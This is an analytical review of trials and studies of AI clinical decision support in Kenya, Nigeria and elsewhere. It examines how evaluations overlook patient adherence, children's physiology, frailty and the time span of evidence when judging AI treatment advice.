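UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a diagnostic research group at the University of California, San Francisco, warns that the reported reductions in errors may be inflated because error rates were unusually high at the start and errors were measured in a non-standard way. The published figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool. The raters also disagreed a good deal about which visits contained a treatment error. Agreement between two physicians was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

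Another problem is that the raters saw only the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the same questions but recorded more of the answers would therefore look better. This probably explains part of the largest improvement, a 32% reduction in errors in taking the patient's history. It explains the fall in wrong prescriptions less convincingly.

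Penda also phoned patients after eight days. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of the patients had no follow-up data. Even complete answers would have been an imperfect measure of good care. Patients given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere than other patients (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

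### Later trials

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomized trial that followed almost immediately in the same clinic network. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool but had no role in the trial.

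Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, probably partly because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group.

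The result rules out a large harm or benefit more convincingly than a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that comments on notes. They estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. Yet when expert physicians reviewed 2,000 of the notes, they rated the diagnoses and treatment plans from the AI group as clearly better. Both Nairobi studies therefore found better plans in the notes but no measurable difference in patient outcomes.

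One explanation is that the real benefits were too small or too slow to appear within two weeks. Another is that plans judged from notes look better than they are. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested the second explanation in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each of 660 patients, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patient, and later judged the original and revised plans without being told which was which. Because a software error kept the order of the plans from being random in the first weeks, the ratings come only from later visits.

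The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the tool's comments, and said in 95% of visits that it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that share by less than one percentage point. The revised plans left out needed medicines slightly less often but included more useless tests. The laboratory results were also mixed. The advice led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infection, and it did not significantly increase the number of cases found.

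Academic doctors who had never met the patients rated the revisions more favourably. They reviewed the notes for 59 patients, and by their ratings the revisions reduced the share of plans with an error by about 16 percentage points. The treating physicians' ratings for the same patients showed a drop of about four points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues had picked the 59 cases for serious errors or large changes between versions, so they were not a random sample. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that a reviewer's distance from the patient can affect their verdict on an AI system.

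Much of the disagreement was over patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic doctors expected the extra treatment the model suggested to help these patients more than the treating physicians did. The academic doctors had more training and may have judged the long-term risks better, but the treating physicians had spoken to the patients and may have had reasons to doubt that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The study can't show who was right because nobody followed the patients for long enough.

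### Which premises a working clinic tests

Live use exposes assumptions about the clinic that no benchmark covers. Penda's staff tested AI Consult extensively before releasing it, but they didn't discover that it slowed down when many people used it at once until they watched clinicians at work. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the advice came too late. Early versions also recommended tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Penda fixed the software and coached its clinicians to write notes during the visit.

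The assumption that clinicians act on advice also failed at first. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool made 4% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. A hospital that bought the same software without the coaching might get only the smaller effect. It would also need to allow more time per visit, since clinicians spent a median of 16 minutes on each visit with AI Consult and 13 without it, although the later trial found almost no difference.

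Even a test in a working clinic can miss other assumptions. The physicians who rated the model's effects worked from the same incomplete record as the model. Penda's safety reports include cases in which AI Consult could not have helped because the necessary detail was never entered or the patient left early. The Kano study avoids this problem by sending a second clinician to see the patient, but the system's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study couldn't test whether a clinic can deliver the plan or whether a patient will follow it.

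In Nairobi the advice did affect treatment, and a patient who stopped taking the medicine might well have been counted as a treatment failure. But neither study measured adherence, so such a failure can't be distinguished from one caused by a poor plan. The studies also didn't measure whether the plan matched what the patient wanted. Patients in the trial were equally satisfied with and without AI, but a patient can be satisfied with a consultation and still have preferred a different treatment.

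Patient selection left out some of the hardest cases. Korom and colleagues excluded visits under Penda's programme for long-term blood pressure care, and only 1.5% of the patients in the later trial were over 55. That trial also excluded people whom researchers could not contact for follow-up or who did not want contact. They may be among the least likely to come back for a repeat prescription or a second test.

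## Does the recommendation assume that patients will follow it?

Neither of the Nairobi studies measured adherence, which is how closely a patient follows a clinician's recommendations for treatment and follow-up. Most of the data behind AI systems doesn't include it either. A medical record shows that a doctor prescribed a drug, and pharmacy data may show that the patient collected it, but neither shows whether she took it.

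Clinical trials often track adherence more closely than routine care does, but their participants have agreed to take part, met the entry criteria and usually get more reminders and check-ups than ordinary patients. Trials normally measure a drug's benefit by comparing everyone assigned to it with everyone assigned to the alternative, so the published benefit already reflects how well participants took their pills. Patients who take fewer pills can usually expect less benefit. Guideline writers rely heavily on such trials and seldom add a second-best plan for people who can't manage the best one.

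### How adherence can reverse a comparison

In a hypothetical case, regimen A requires several pills a day and has some unpleasant side effects, while regimen B requires only one pill a day.

| | Regimen A | Regimen B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the risk of a heart attack if taken in full | 40% | 25% |
| Adherence in this clinic | 50% | 90% |
| Average cut in risk in this clinic | 20% | 22.5% |

Suppose 200 out of 1,000 untreated patients would have a heart attack. If everyone took every pill, regimen A would prevent 80 of these heart attacks and regimen B would prevent 50. With the clinic's actual adherence, A would prevent 40 and B would prevent 45. A system that assumed full adherence would recommend A, even though B would prevent five more heart attacks at this clinic.

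A is better only if its adherence exceeds 22.5 ÷ 40, or about 56%. So to choose between them, the clinic needs only a good idea of whether its patients' adherence to A would be above or below 56%. It could also try to raise adherence to A, for example by combining pills or treating the side effects. At 60% adherence, A would cut risk by 24% and be the better choice again.

These figures are based on the assumption that benefit is proportional to adherence, so that half the pills give half the benefit. But a long-acting drug may still work well when a patient misses an occasional dose, and some treatments fail almost completely if the patient interrupts them. If half the pills in regimen A gave 60% of its full benefit, A would cut risk by 24% at 50% adherence.

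An average of 50% can also hide large differences between patients. Suppose half of the 1,000 patients would take A exactly as prescribed and the other half wouldn't take it at all. Suppose also that the first half would take all of their B and the second half would take 80% of it, which gives the same 90% overall. If the clinic knew which patients were in each half, it could give A to the first and B to the second, preventing 60 heart attacks, compared with 45 if everyone got B. In this example, finding out about individual patients prevents more additional heart attacks than picking the better regimen for the whole clinic.

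### The case for learning from real outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid think the underlying problem is that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, meaning what happened to actual patients after a particular treatment. They compare this with medicine before the 1990s, when doctors relied too much on expert opinion and researchers too much on surrogate endpoints. Language models now learn about treatment mostly from texts, and researchers mostly score the models' advice against texts and opinions too.

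Their evidence on scoring is strong. From a systematic review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models, they examined the 789 that nominally involved treatment. In 702 of these, the reference answers came from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable tests of treatment advice that used real outcomes.

Scoring criteria written by clinicians don't necessarily reflect their practical experience. In HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI benchmark built on clinicians' judgments, Kaul and Khurshid traced about 86% of the criteria on clinical facts or decisions directly to a guideline or similar document. Large studies suggest that the care clinicians provide matches guidelines only 55 to 60% of the time. Outdated knowledge surely explains some of the gap, but some of it may be sensible adjustment to the patient. One study found that doctors may follow guidelines less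 closely when they treat their own relatives, which is hard to explain by ignorance or lack of care.

The case of the 87-year-old woman with heart failure who had missed medication shows how assuming adherence can affect advice. OpenEvidence mentioned her adherence and recommended detailed counselling about it, but its drug plan would have given her more pills, whereas her physician's plan gave her fewer.

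Two other products did somewhat better on the same case. ChatGPT for Clinicians suggested once-daily regimens where possible, pharmacy blister packs and caregiver help, and it advised checking adherence before changing the diuretic. ChatGPT for Healthcare also addressed adherence, but suggested a temporary increase in the diuretic. A model can therefore address adherence without being trained on real outcomes. However, neither product identified another drug as the cause of the swelling.

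In the paper's other guideline example, which is about outdated evidence, OpenEvidence recommended a statin for a 37-year-old man based on a 2018 cholesterol guideline. Its reasoning left out a newer and probably more accurate blood test in his record. Kaul and Khurshid dispute how the system reached the recommendation, but not the recommendation itself.

Kaul and Khurshid want developers to train models more on long-term patient records and insurance claims, and to test them more against the results of randomized experiments. This would only partly help with adherence. When records pair a prescription with its outcome but don't show whether the patient took the drug, a good drug that patients often skip looks like a weak one. Insurance claims help more because they show refills. Randomized trials have the selection problem described above. Kaul and Khurshid acknowledge that artificial entry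 criteria and dropouts can distort trials, but reply that a model can account for a trial's design when predicting its result. That may work for predicting trials, but someone would still need data on how ordinary patients take the drug.

### When blood pressure seems to resist treatment

High blood pressure is a clear example of a condition where a recommendation can wrongly assume that the patient is taking the pills already prescribed. Doctors call high blood pressure resistant when it stays at or above 130/80 despite the highest tolerable doses of three drugs, including a diuretic, or when the patient needs four or more drugs to control it. *Resistant Hypertension* (2026), an article in *Reviews in Cardiovascular Medicine*, adds that doctors must first rule out false resistance. This is usually caused by patients not taking their drugs as prescribed or by the white-coat effect, a rise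 in blood pressure brought on by the clinic visit.

Suppose a man's record shows that his doctor prescribed three suitable drugs and that his blood pressure is 156/94. The record doesn't show whether he takes the drugs. If an AI system infers that he does, intensifying his treatment, perhaps with a fourth drug, looks like the obvious next step. But if he stopped two of the drugs in the spring, he doesn't have resistant hypertension, and he may well not take the fourth drug either. The advice could even be dangerous if he later took all four at once, for example in a hospital where nurses hand out the pills.

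Nonadherence is common. The Korean Society of Hypertension's consensus document, *Resistant hypertension*, cites a meta-analysis of 42 studies with 71,353 patients whose hypertension appeared resistant, of whom 37% on average were nonadherent. If a system recommended intensifying treatment for 100 such patients, its assumption that they were taking their drugs as prescribed would be false for about 37 of them.

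The average covers a range from 3% to 86%, though, and the results depend heavily on how nonadherence is measured. It was 20% in studies that used indirect methods, such as questionnaires, pill counts and refill rates, and 46% in studies that used direct methods, such as watching patients take their pills or measuring drugs in the body. These figures come from different groups of patients, but the gap suggests that questionnaires and refill records miss many nonadherent patients.

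Even blood tests can miss patients who skip some of their pills. *Monitoring antihypertensive drug concentrations to determine nonadherence in hypertensive patients* reports tests on 142 outpatients who had high blood pressure despite a prescription for at least two drugs. The researchers classed 111 (78%) as adherent. They counted patients as nonadherent only if the drug was completely absent from their blood, so someone who took half the pills could easily have been classed as adherent.

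Guidelines handle this problem better than Kaul and Khurshid's general criticism suggests. A Pharmacy Times commentary (2026) on the 2025 American guideline advises ruling out nonadherence before adding a drug. The American Heart Association's *2025 High Blood Pressure Guideline* (2025) also promotes home monitoring and pills that combine several drugs. For pressures of 140/90 or above, it prefers to start with two drugs in one pill, partly to improve adherence, according to epocrates' *new hypertension guideline calls for earlier treatment and team based care*. A system that followed this guidance would ask whether the patient is taking the current pills before suggesting another drug. The risk comes from systems that go straight to the treatment steps, or that assume patients take every drug on their medication list.

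### Follow-up that patients can't attend

Follow-up advice also depends on adherence, and the obstacle is often outside the patient's control. After treatment for head and neck cancer, a patient may need regular visits, repeated endoscopies and scans, and tests of swallowing and voice. The purpose is to find a recurrence while further treatment can still work.

According to *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning*, patients in remote regions are more likely to drop out of such programmes, and patients from low-resource settings are substantially less likely to complete the schedule. Insurance coverage also matters, and older patients with declining function or several illnesses often receive fragmented care. Kuo gives no dropout rates, so his account shows which assumptions a clinician should check but not how often they are false.

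Patients can easily miss part of a demanding schedule even when their attendance is fairly good. If a patient has an 80% chance of making each of six visits, and the chances are independent, the chance of making all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Real attendance isn't independent, because someone who has lost her lift to the hospital will probably miss several visits in a row. Consecutive absences are worse for surveillance than the same number of scattered ones, because a recurrence can grow undetected for longer.

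A system that recommends visits every two months without information on how far away the patient lives may produce less surveillance than one that recommends fewer visits at a nearer clinic. Whether the lighter schedule is better depends on how many recurrences it would miss. Trials that compared schedules only among people who could attend would not settle whether it is better.

The recommendation can also be too hard for a family to follow. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026), in *Rethinking Health Agents*, describe an invented case that a kidney specialist and a dietitian checked for realism. Alex, aged 16, has chronic kidney disease and raised blood pressure, and his doctors recommend a strict low-salt diet, daily medicine and regular monitoring. He and his parent agree without mentioning concerns. At home the meals are low in salt, but at school he eats cafeteria food and shares snacks with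 his friends. His parent asks a chatbot for meal plans, but the suggestions don't fit the family's budget, food traditions or school schedule. By the next visit he has followed the diet only some of the time, although his doctors' plan was medically sound.

### When a model learns from shortages

A system trained on local practice may learn to recommend care that was given only because of a shortage, as if it were good medicine. Such training still seems a natural way to make the system's advice feasible.

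In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used notes on 699 patients, nearly all children, from two groups treated at specialist referral centres in Uganda. A language model had to predict which of ten epilepsy drugs, alone or in combination, the treating doctor had prescribed. Neurologists who reviewed the model's reasoning found that its errors reflected Western prescribing habits that didn't suit local practice.

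The team then let the system learn from 50 patients without retraining the underlying model. One copy of the model proposed three regimens for each visit, a second compared them with the doctor's prescription and suggested a lesson, and a third added lessons to the instructions when they recurred across visits. The table shows how often the three regimens included the doctor's choice at first visits where the doctor prescribed a single drug.

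| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 44% | 53% |
| Instructions written with clinicians' help | 78% | 77% |
| Instructions learned from 50 local patients | 90% | 87% |

All 50 patients came from the first group, so the result in the second group shows that the lessons carried over to other clinicians and patients. First visits with a combination of drugs were much harder. Even the learned instructions succeeded in only 31% of them in the first group and 40% in the second.

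This is impressive for so little data, but it measures agreement with doctors, not whether the children had fewer seizures. Doctors in these clinics choose drugs partly on medical grounds and partly by what is available, what families can afford and whether the patient can return for monitoring. As Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge, a model that matches local practice "may therefore also learn local resource constraints". The prescriptions don't show which reason was decisive. If a pharmacy lacked a better drug for two years, the model could keep recommending the substitute after the better drug arrived.

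The system's confidence score doesn't solve this problem and could make it harder to notice. The score is meant to send uncertain cases to a specialist, and it works well for predicting what doctors do. In the half of the second group's cases where the model was most confident, its first choice matched the prescription 95% of the time. But if every doctor prescribes the same substitute because nothing else is in stock, the model will probably recommend it with high confidence, which makes a specialist less likely to review the case. Rajesh and colleagues list amplifying unfair local constraints as a possible harm, and they want clinicians to oversee every recommendation. They are also working on predicting seizure reduction directly.

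The original Western defaults were not a good alternative, since advice to prescribe a drug the family can't get is useless. A safer design would recommend both the best drug overall and the best one in stock. The clinician could then treat the child today, and the clinic would have a record of how the shortage was worsening its patients' care.

### The risk of assuming too little

Assuming that a patient won't cope is a mistake, as is assuming perfect adherence. A system trained on records showing that people from remote areas often miss appointments might recommend less surveillance to everyone with a rural address. Patients who would have made the journey would then get worse care because others in remote areas missed appointments. The same could happen to patients who are poor, elderly or mentally ill. The assumption could also reinforce itself, because new records would show these patients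 receiving less treatment, and the next model would be trained on those records.

This is a serious objection to using adherence as one more input to a prediction, but a much weaker one to checking adherence, because a patient's own behaviour can be very different from the group's. The blood-test study offers some support for this. The only important factor it identified was a kidney transplant, which was associated with about three times the odds of adherence. With 142 patients, the study could easily have missed weaker patterns, but a clinician guessing from general impressions would probably have misjudged many of these patients.

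So clinicians should ask about adherence or measure it rather than infer it from a patient's group. Asking takes little effort and also brings out why a patient misses doses, which determines what to do next. A patient who can't afford the pills needs something different from one who feels dizzy when she takes them. But patients don't always tell the truth about missed doses, and Alex's family played down his lapses. Experiments have also found that clinicians often fail to follow up on hints about a patient's circumstances.

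Measurement can fill some of the gaps. Besides blood and urine tests, *Measurement Tools and Utility of Hair Analysis for Screening Adherence* lists bodily signs that a drug is acting, such as a slow pulse in someone on beta blockers. For patients prescribed blood pressure drugs and a statin in one combined pill, the Korean consensus document suggests using their cholesterol level as a rough indication of whether they are taking it. Each method has limits. Refill records show only that the patient has the pills, and a blood test can look fine if she took them just before the appointment.

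Software can help collect this information. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested a system that drafts a report from medication lists, refills, home devices and a short dialogue with the patient. The system flags missing data instead of guessing, and marks a case as urgent if the patient has skipped an essential check, such as daily blood pressure readings. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports and rated the descriptions of adherence about as good as their own (5.25 on a scale where 5 meant equal). They saved no time, because they still felt obliged to check everything. The pilot was very small, and nobody compared the reports with drug levels or pill counts, so it doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate.

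When adherence remains unknown, a system can make its advice conditional on it. For the woman with glaucoma, it could recommend a review in six months if she uses her drops on most days and in three months if she doesn't. Chung and colleagues similarly propose a tool that would project Alex's blood pressure under different levels of adherence, so that he, his parent and his doctor could discuss what is realistic. They haven't built or tested it. The projections would also need data on how partial adherence affects blood pressure, which prescriptions alone can't provide.

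## Does it fit the patient's stage of development?

A plan suited to an adult can work poorly for a three-year-old, even if the family follows it exactly. Growth changes what counts as normal, so a resting heart rate of 130 is ordinary in a young baby but alarming in an adult. Growth also changes how the body handles drugs. Newborns clear many drugs slowly because their livers and kidneys are immature, which is why the antibiotic chloramphenicol killed some of them in the 1950s. Toddlers clear many drugs faster for their weight than adults do, so they often need more per kilogram. Scaling down an adult dose by weight can therefore give a newborn too much and a toddler too little.

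Diseases can also take a different course in children. Some problems go away as a child's anatomy matures, and others are worse than in adults. *Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* gives the example of cholesteatoma, a destructive growth of skin in the middle ear that can return long after surgery. It tends to grow more aggressively in children, so a follow-up plan based on adult patients may not be intensive enough for a child.

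### The same creatinine in a man and a small child

Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that the kidneys remove from the blood. Doctors use its level to estimate the filtration rate, which is how much blood plasma the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted to a standard body size (mL/min/1.73 m²). For adults, a common formula is the 2021 CKD-EPI equation. For a man with a creatinine of at least 0.9 mg/dL, it is:

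filtration rate = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

For children, doctors often use the bedside Schwartz equation, which needs height instead of age:

filtration rate = 0.413 × height in cm ÷ creatinine

| | Man aged 30 | Child 95 cm tall |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Calculation | 142 × 1 × 0.9938³⁰ | 0.413 × 95 ÷ 0.9 |
| Estimated filtration rate | 118 | 44 |

The man's kidneys are normal, while the child, who is probably about three, has lost more than half of normal kidney function. Small children have little muscle and make little creatinine, so a level of 0.9 means the child's kidneys are clearing it slowly. A healthy child of this height might have a creatinine of 0.3, which gives a filtration rate of 131.

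A system that compared the child's result with the adult normal range would classify it as normal. It could miss the kidney disease and recommend a full dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. If the drug left the body only through the kidneys, it would build up with repeated doses to about three times the intended level (131 ÷ 44). The Schwartz equation gives only an estimate, and its developers derived it from children with kidney disease, but its usual error is far too small to explain the gap between 44 and 118.

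### Ear tubes in children with cleft palate

Nearly all children born with a cleft palate get glue ear, a build-up of fluid behind the eardrum that muffles hearing. The Eustachian tube, which connects the middle ear to the throat, doesn't open properly in these children, so the fluid can't drain. Surgeons can treat glue ear by putting a small ventilation tube through the eardrum. Kuo points out that Eustachian tube function typically improves after about age six to seven and a half, and that an AI system which ignores this may recommend surgery too early.

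Kuo cites his own earlier review for these ages. *Glue Ear in Children with Cleft Lip and Palate* (2018), which draws on several of his articles, attributes the ages to *Recovery of eustachian tube function and hearing outcome* (1994). For that study, Smith, DiRuggiero and Jones looked back at the records of 81 patients. Eustachian tube function recovered an average of 6.0 years after the operation to close the palate, with a range from 1.0 to 10.3 years. Surgeons often close the palate at around age one, so the average child would recover at about seven, which fits Kuo's figure. But the study counted from the operation, not from birth, and the range is too wide for the average to be much help in predicting when one child will recover. Some patients hadn't recovered by their last visit, even after six years or more.

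The same study also supports early treatment. Hearing was abnormal in 67% of ears before the patients got ventilation tubes and in 7.5% afterwards. Waiting for the Eustachian tube to mature could mean years of muffled hearing while a child is learning to talk and starting school.

More recent evidence on hearing supports the same conclusion. In *Impact of Tympanostomy Tube Placement on Hearing Outcomes*, Wijnants, Widdershoven and colleagues (2025) studied 44 children who got tubes during palate surgery. Their hearing improved by an average of 14 decibels, according to HealthDay's *Tympanostomy Tube Placement Improves Hearing for Children With Cleft Palate* (2025). This was a before-and-after comparison, so some of the gain may have come from the palate repair or growing older.

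The case is weaker for speech. Four of the studies in *Glue Ear in Children with Cleft Lip and Palate* that compared children with and without tubes found no difference in speech or language, while a fifth found clearer consonants nine years after early treatment. Tubes also have risks. Eardrums perforated in up to 19% of treated ears and up to 7% of untreated ones, although researchers followed the treated ears for longer. The British guidance described in the review advises against routinely inserting tubes during palate repair without careful ear and hearing tests. The American guidance suggests considering them once fluid has persisted for three months, because in these children it is unlikely to clear by itself soon.

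Kuo is right that a system should know that the Eustachian tube matures, but this doesn't determine when to operate. For a two-year-old with substantial hearing loss, the assumption that she will grow out of it is as untested as the assumption that she needs surgery because she has fluid. The child's current hearing and speech matter more than the average age of recovery.

### Which devices have been tested in children?

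*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examined the labels of the AI devices on the FDA's list in November 2024.

| What the label specifies | Devices (of 952) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about age | 565 |
| All ages, or adults and children in general terms | 102 |
| Particular ages under 18 | 42 |
| Children only | 5 |

The five children-only devices are among the 42. None of the 102 devices with a general label listed a registered trial, so a clinician can't easily find out whether anyone tested them in children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric neuroradiology* lists devices that are advertised for children or for all ages, though some of their uses, such as dementia, have little to do with children. An "all ages" label may sometimes mean only that nobody considered age.

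A study described in Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children* counted more devices labelled for children, 149 of 876. Most of the difference probably comes from the general labels, which Zapotoczny and colleagues counted separately. The use of data from children was reported for only 19% of the 149. Another 15% had been validated only on adults, and nothing on this was reported for the remaining 66%.

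Even the word "pediatric" needs checking, because for devices, FDA applies it to patients aged 21 or younger. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices with specific labels that covered some patients under 22, but 74 were for people aged 18 or over.

Clearer labels would help, but they could backfire. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026), three specialists warn that if companies must declare whether a device is for children while testing in children remains expensive, many will simply write "not indicated for pediatric use". Clinicians would then know which devices aren't indicated for children, but they would have no more tools for children than before.

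### How adult-trained models perform on children

*Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that applied imaging models trained on adults to children without adapting the models. Eighteen reported worse performance. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
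| Lung nodules on CT, share found (MONAI) | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Lung nodules on CT, share found (FlyerScan) | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| Outlining organs on CT, overlap with an expert's outline (1 is perfect) | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 at ages 0–2 |
| Pneumonia on X-ray, c statistic | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Thyroid nodules, share of benign ones correctly cleared | 52% | 36% |
| Thyroid nodules, c statistic (AI-Thyroid) | 0.92–0.94 | 0.91–0.93 |

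Some of the adult figures come from separate studies, so the size of each drop is approximate. Baylor College of Medicine uses the 36% figure for thyroid nodules to show how badly adult AI can do in children, but that system was already poor at recognizing benign nodules in adults. The other thyroid system, AI-Thyroid, did about as well in children as in adults. The organ a system examines is therefore not enough to predict whether it will work in children.

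Some of the failures have clear anatomical causes. In the lung study, the children's nodules averaged 5.4 mm across, compared with 11.0 mm in adults. Software for detecting spinal fractures did not reliably distinguish mild fractures from the slight wedge shape that is normal in growing vertebrae. Training on children's scans can fix some of these problems. When researchers included them in the training data for the organ-outlining model, its overlap scores rose to between 0.79 and 0.97 across all organs and age groups.

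A child's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so the threshold for calling it enlarged should be higher. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) trained models on four mainly adult sets of X-rays to detect enlarged hearts, then tested them on X-rays of healthy children aged ten and under. The younger the child, the more often the models wrongly reported an enlarged heart. All the children's X-rays came from one hospital in Vietnam, which could explain a generally high error rate but is less likely to explain the steady trend with age.

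AI built for adults often works better on older children than on younger ones. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial product for adults, on 958 children aged 2 to 14 at a German hospital. The software correctly cleared 90% of the normal X-rays at ages 7 to 14 but only 74% at ages 2 to 6. It scores each finding from 0 to 100 and, for adults, reports anything above 15. The best overall cut-off for these children was 44.5, which would have reduced false alarms from 134 to about 58 but increased missed cases from 25 to 40.

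Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much a missed case would harm the child. The team also chose the new cut-off using the same X-rays they tested it on, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on others. Another study in Laborie and colleagues' review tested adult chest X-ray software with the same standard cut-off of 15. The best cut-offs for three individual findings in children were between 6 and 14, lower than for adults, so a hospital can't simply look up a single setting for children.

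### Language models and children's doses

Device labels offer no guidance on language models, because FDA had not authorized any device based on one when Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote their article. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* reports that MedGemma, a Google model that handles both images and text, scored 84% on 200 chest X-ray cases, compared with 77% for the best of three trainee radiologists, but it cautions that adult results need data broken down by age before anyone applies them to children. The Ugandan epilepsy study involved mostly children, but it scored only the choice of drug, and a safe prescription also needs the right dose.

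Dosing also depends on the child's recorded weight being current and in the right unit. Suppose a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram, and a baby who weighed 4 kg in March weighs 7 kg in August. A model that uses the March weight will recommend 60 mg instead of 105 mg. If someone enters a toddler's weight of 26 pounds as 26 kilograms, the model will recommend 390 mg instead of about 177 mg. The model applies the rule correctly in both cases. A test question that supplies the child's current weight in the right unit would not reveal either error.

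### Frailty in old age

The balance of benefit and harm changes again late in life, but age is a poor guide to when, because some people are frail at 70 and others are still robust at 85. Frailty is a loss of physical reserve, which means that a minor illness or a drug's side effect can lead to lasting decline.

Suppose a blood pressure drug prevents 10 strokes a year per 1,000 older patients, frail or not, but causes 3 serious falls per 1,000 robust patients and 20 per 1,000 frail ones. If a stroke and a serious fall count equally, the drug prevents a net 7 bad events per 1,000 robust patients and causes a net 10 per 1,000 frail ones. A trial that enrolled mostly robust people would support a recommendation that harms frail patients of the same age.

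Similarly, Kuo notes that for a patient with cholesteatoma who also has heart failure or a clotting disorder, regularly cleaning out the ear may be safer than surgery under general anaesthetic.

Creatinine can mislead here too, because people who have lost a lot of muscle make less of it. For an 85-year-old man with a creatinine of 0.9, the adult equation gives a filtration rate of 84, which looks healthy for his age. If he has lost a lot of muscle, his kidneys may be working much less well than that. A blood test for cystatin C, which depends less on muscle, can help check.

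### Why an age field isn't enough

Most systems receive the patient's age, but they may not use it correctly. For a three-year-old boy with a creatinine of 0.9, the adult kidney equation gives a filtration rate of 139, which is about three times too high and even higher than the 30-year-old's 118. Its developers fitted it to adults, whose filtration falls with age, and for a child it extends that trend backwards. A counterfactual test that changed only the age would show that age affects the result, but not whether the effect is correct.

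A learned model can make the same mistake less visibly, because its training data may include almost no children. Erdman and colleagues found that children made up less than 1% of patients in the public imaging datasets with enough information about age. They estimated that the training data for MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, included 14 children among 8,508 patients. Errors in so small a group would barely lower the overall accuracy, as with the few glaucoma patients in the test set who didn't use their drops.

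Language models can mention a patient's age in their reasoning and still apply an adult threshold, much as they often mentioned patients' values without giving them enough weight.

Age also often stands in for the fact that matters. The child's kidney estimate depends on her height, the old man's depends on how much muscle he has left, and the decision about ear tubes depends on a hearing test. A baby born three months early is less mature than her date of birth suggests. A system can handle age correctly and still give the wrong advice if nobody has recorded these facts.

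## Over what period is the recommendation meant to hold?

Advice can fit a patient's age and circumstances today and still be wrong because of an assumption about time. Three different things can go wrong:

- **The time horizon.** A prediction covers a certain period, such as the next six hours or the next ten years.
- **The length of observation.** Researchers watched the benefits and harms of a treatment for only so long.
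- **The age of the knowledge.** The advice may rest on a guideline or on patient records that newer ones have replaced.

The period a recommendation is meant to cover can differ greatly from the period its evidence covers. For example, a system released this year could predict a patient's ten-year risk from a five-year trial that enrolled patients in the 1990s.

### Five years or ten after ear surgery?

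*Safeguarding Clinical Reasoning* warns against AI advice that treats five years of follow-up as enough after surgery for cholesteatoma, a destructive skin growth in the middle ear. It doesn't cite a system that gave this advice. Kuo writes that surgeons detect nearly 90% of recurrences within five years. He also cites long-term data in which the average time to detection was 10.4 years and 71.4% of cases were detected after more than ten years. These figures can't describe the same patients, because if 90% of cases appear within five years, at most 10% can appear after ten.

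An earlier review by Kuo, *Updates and Knowledge Gaps in Cholesteatoma Research*, takes the 90% from a 2013 article by other authors. It also shows that the 71.4% is five cases out of seven. Those seven come from *How long is long enough to follow up children after cholesteatoma surgery* (Kuo, Shiao and colleagues, 2012), which followed 71 children for an average of 15.4 years after 73 operations. With only seven cases, the true share of late ones could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. The 71.4% is high partly because disease returned within five years in only 1.4% of ears.

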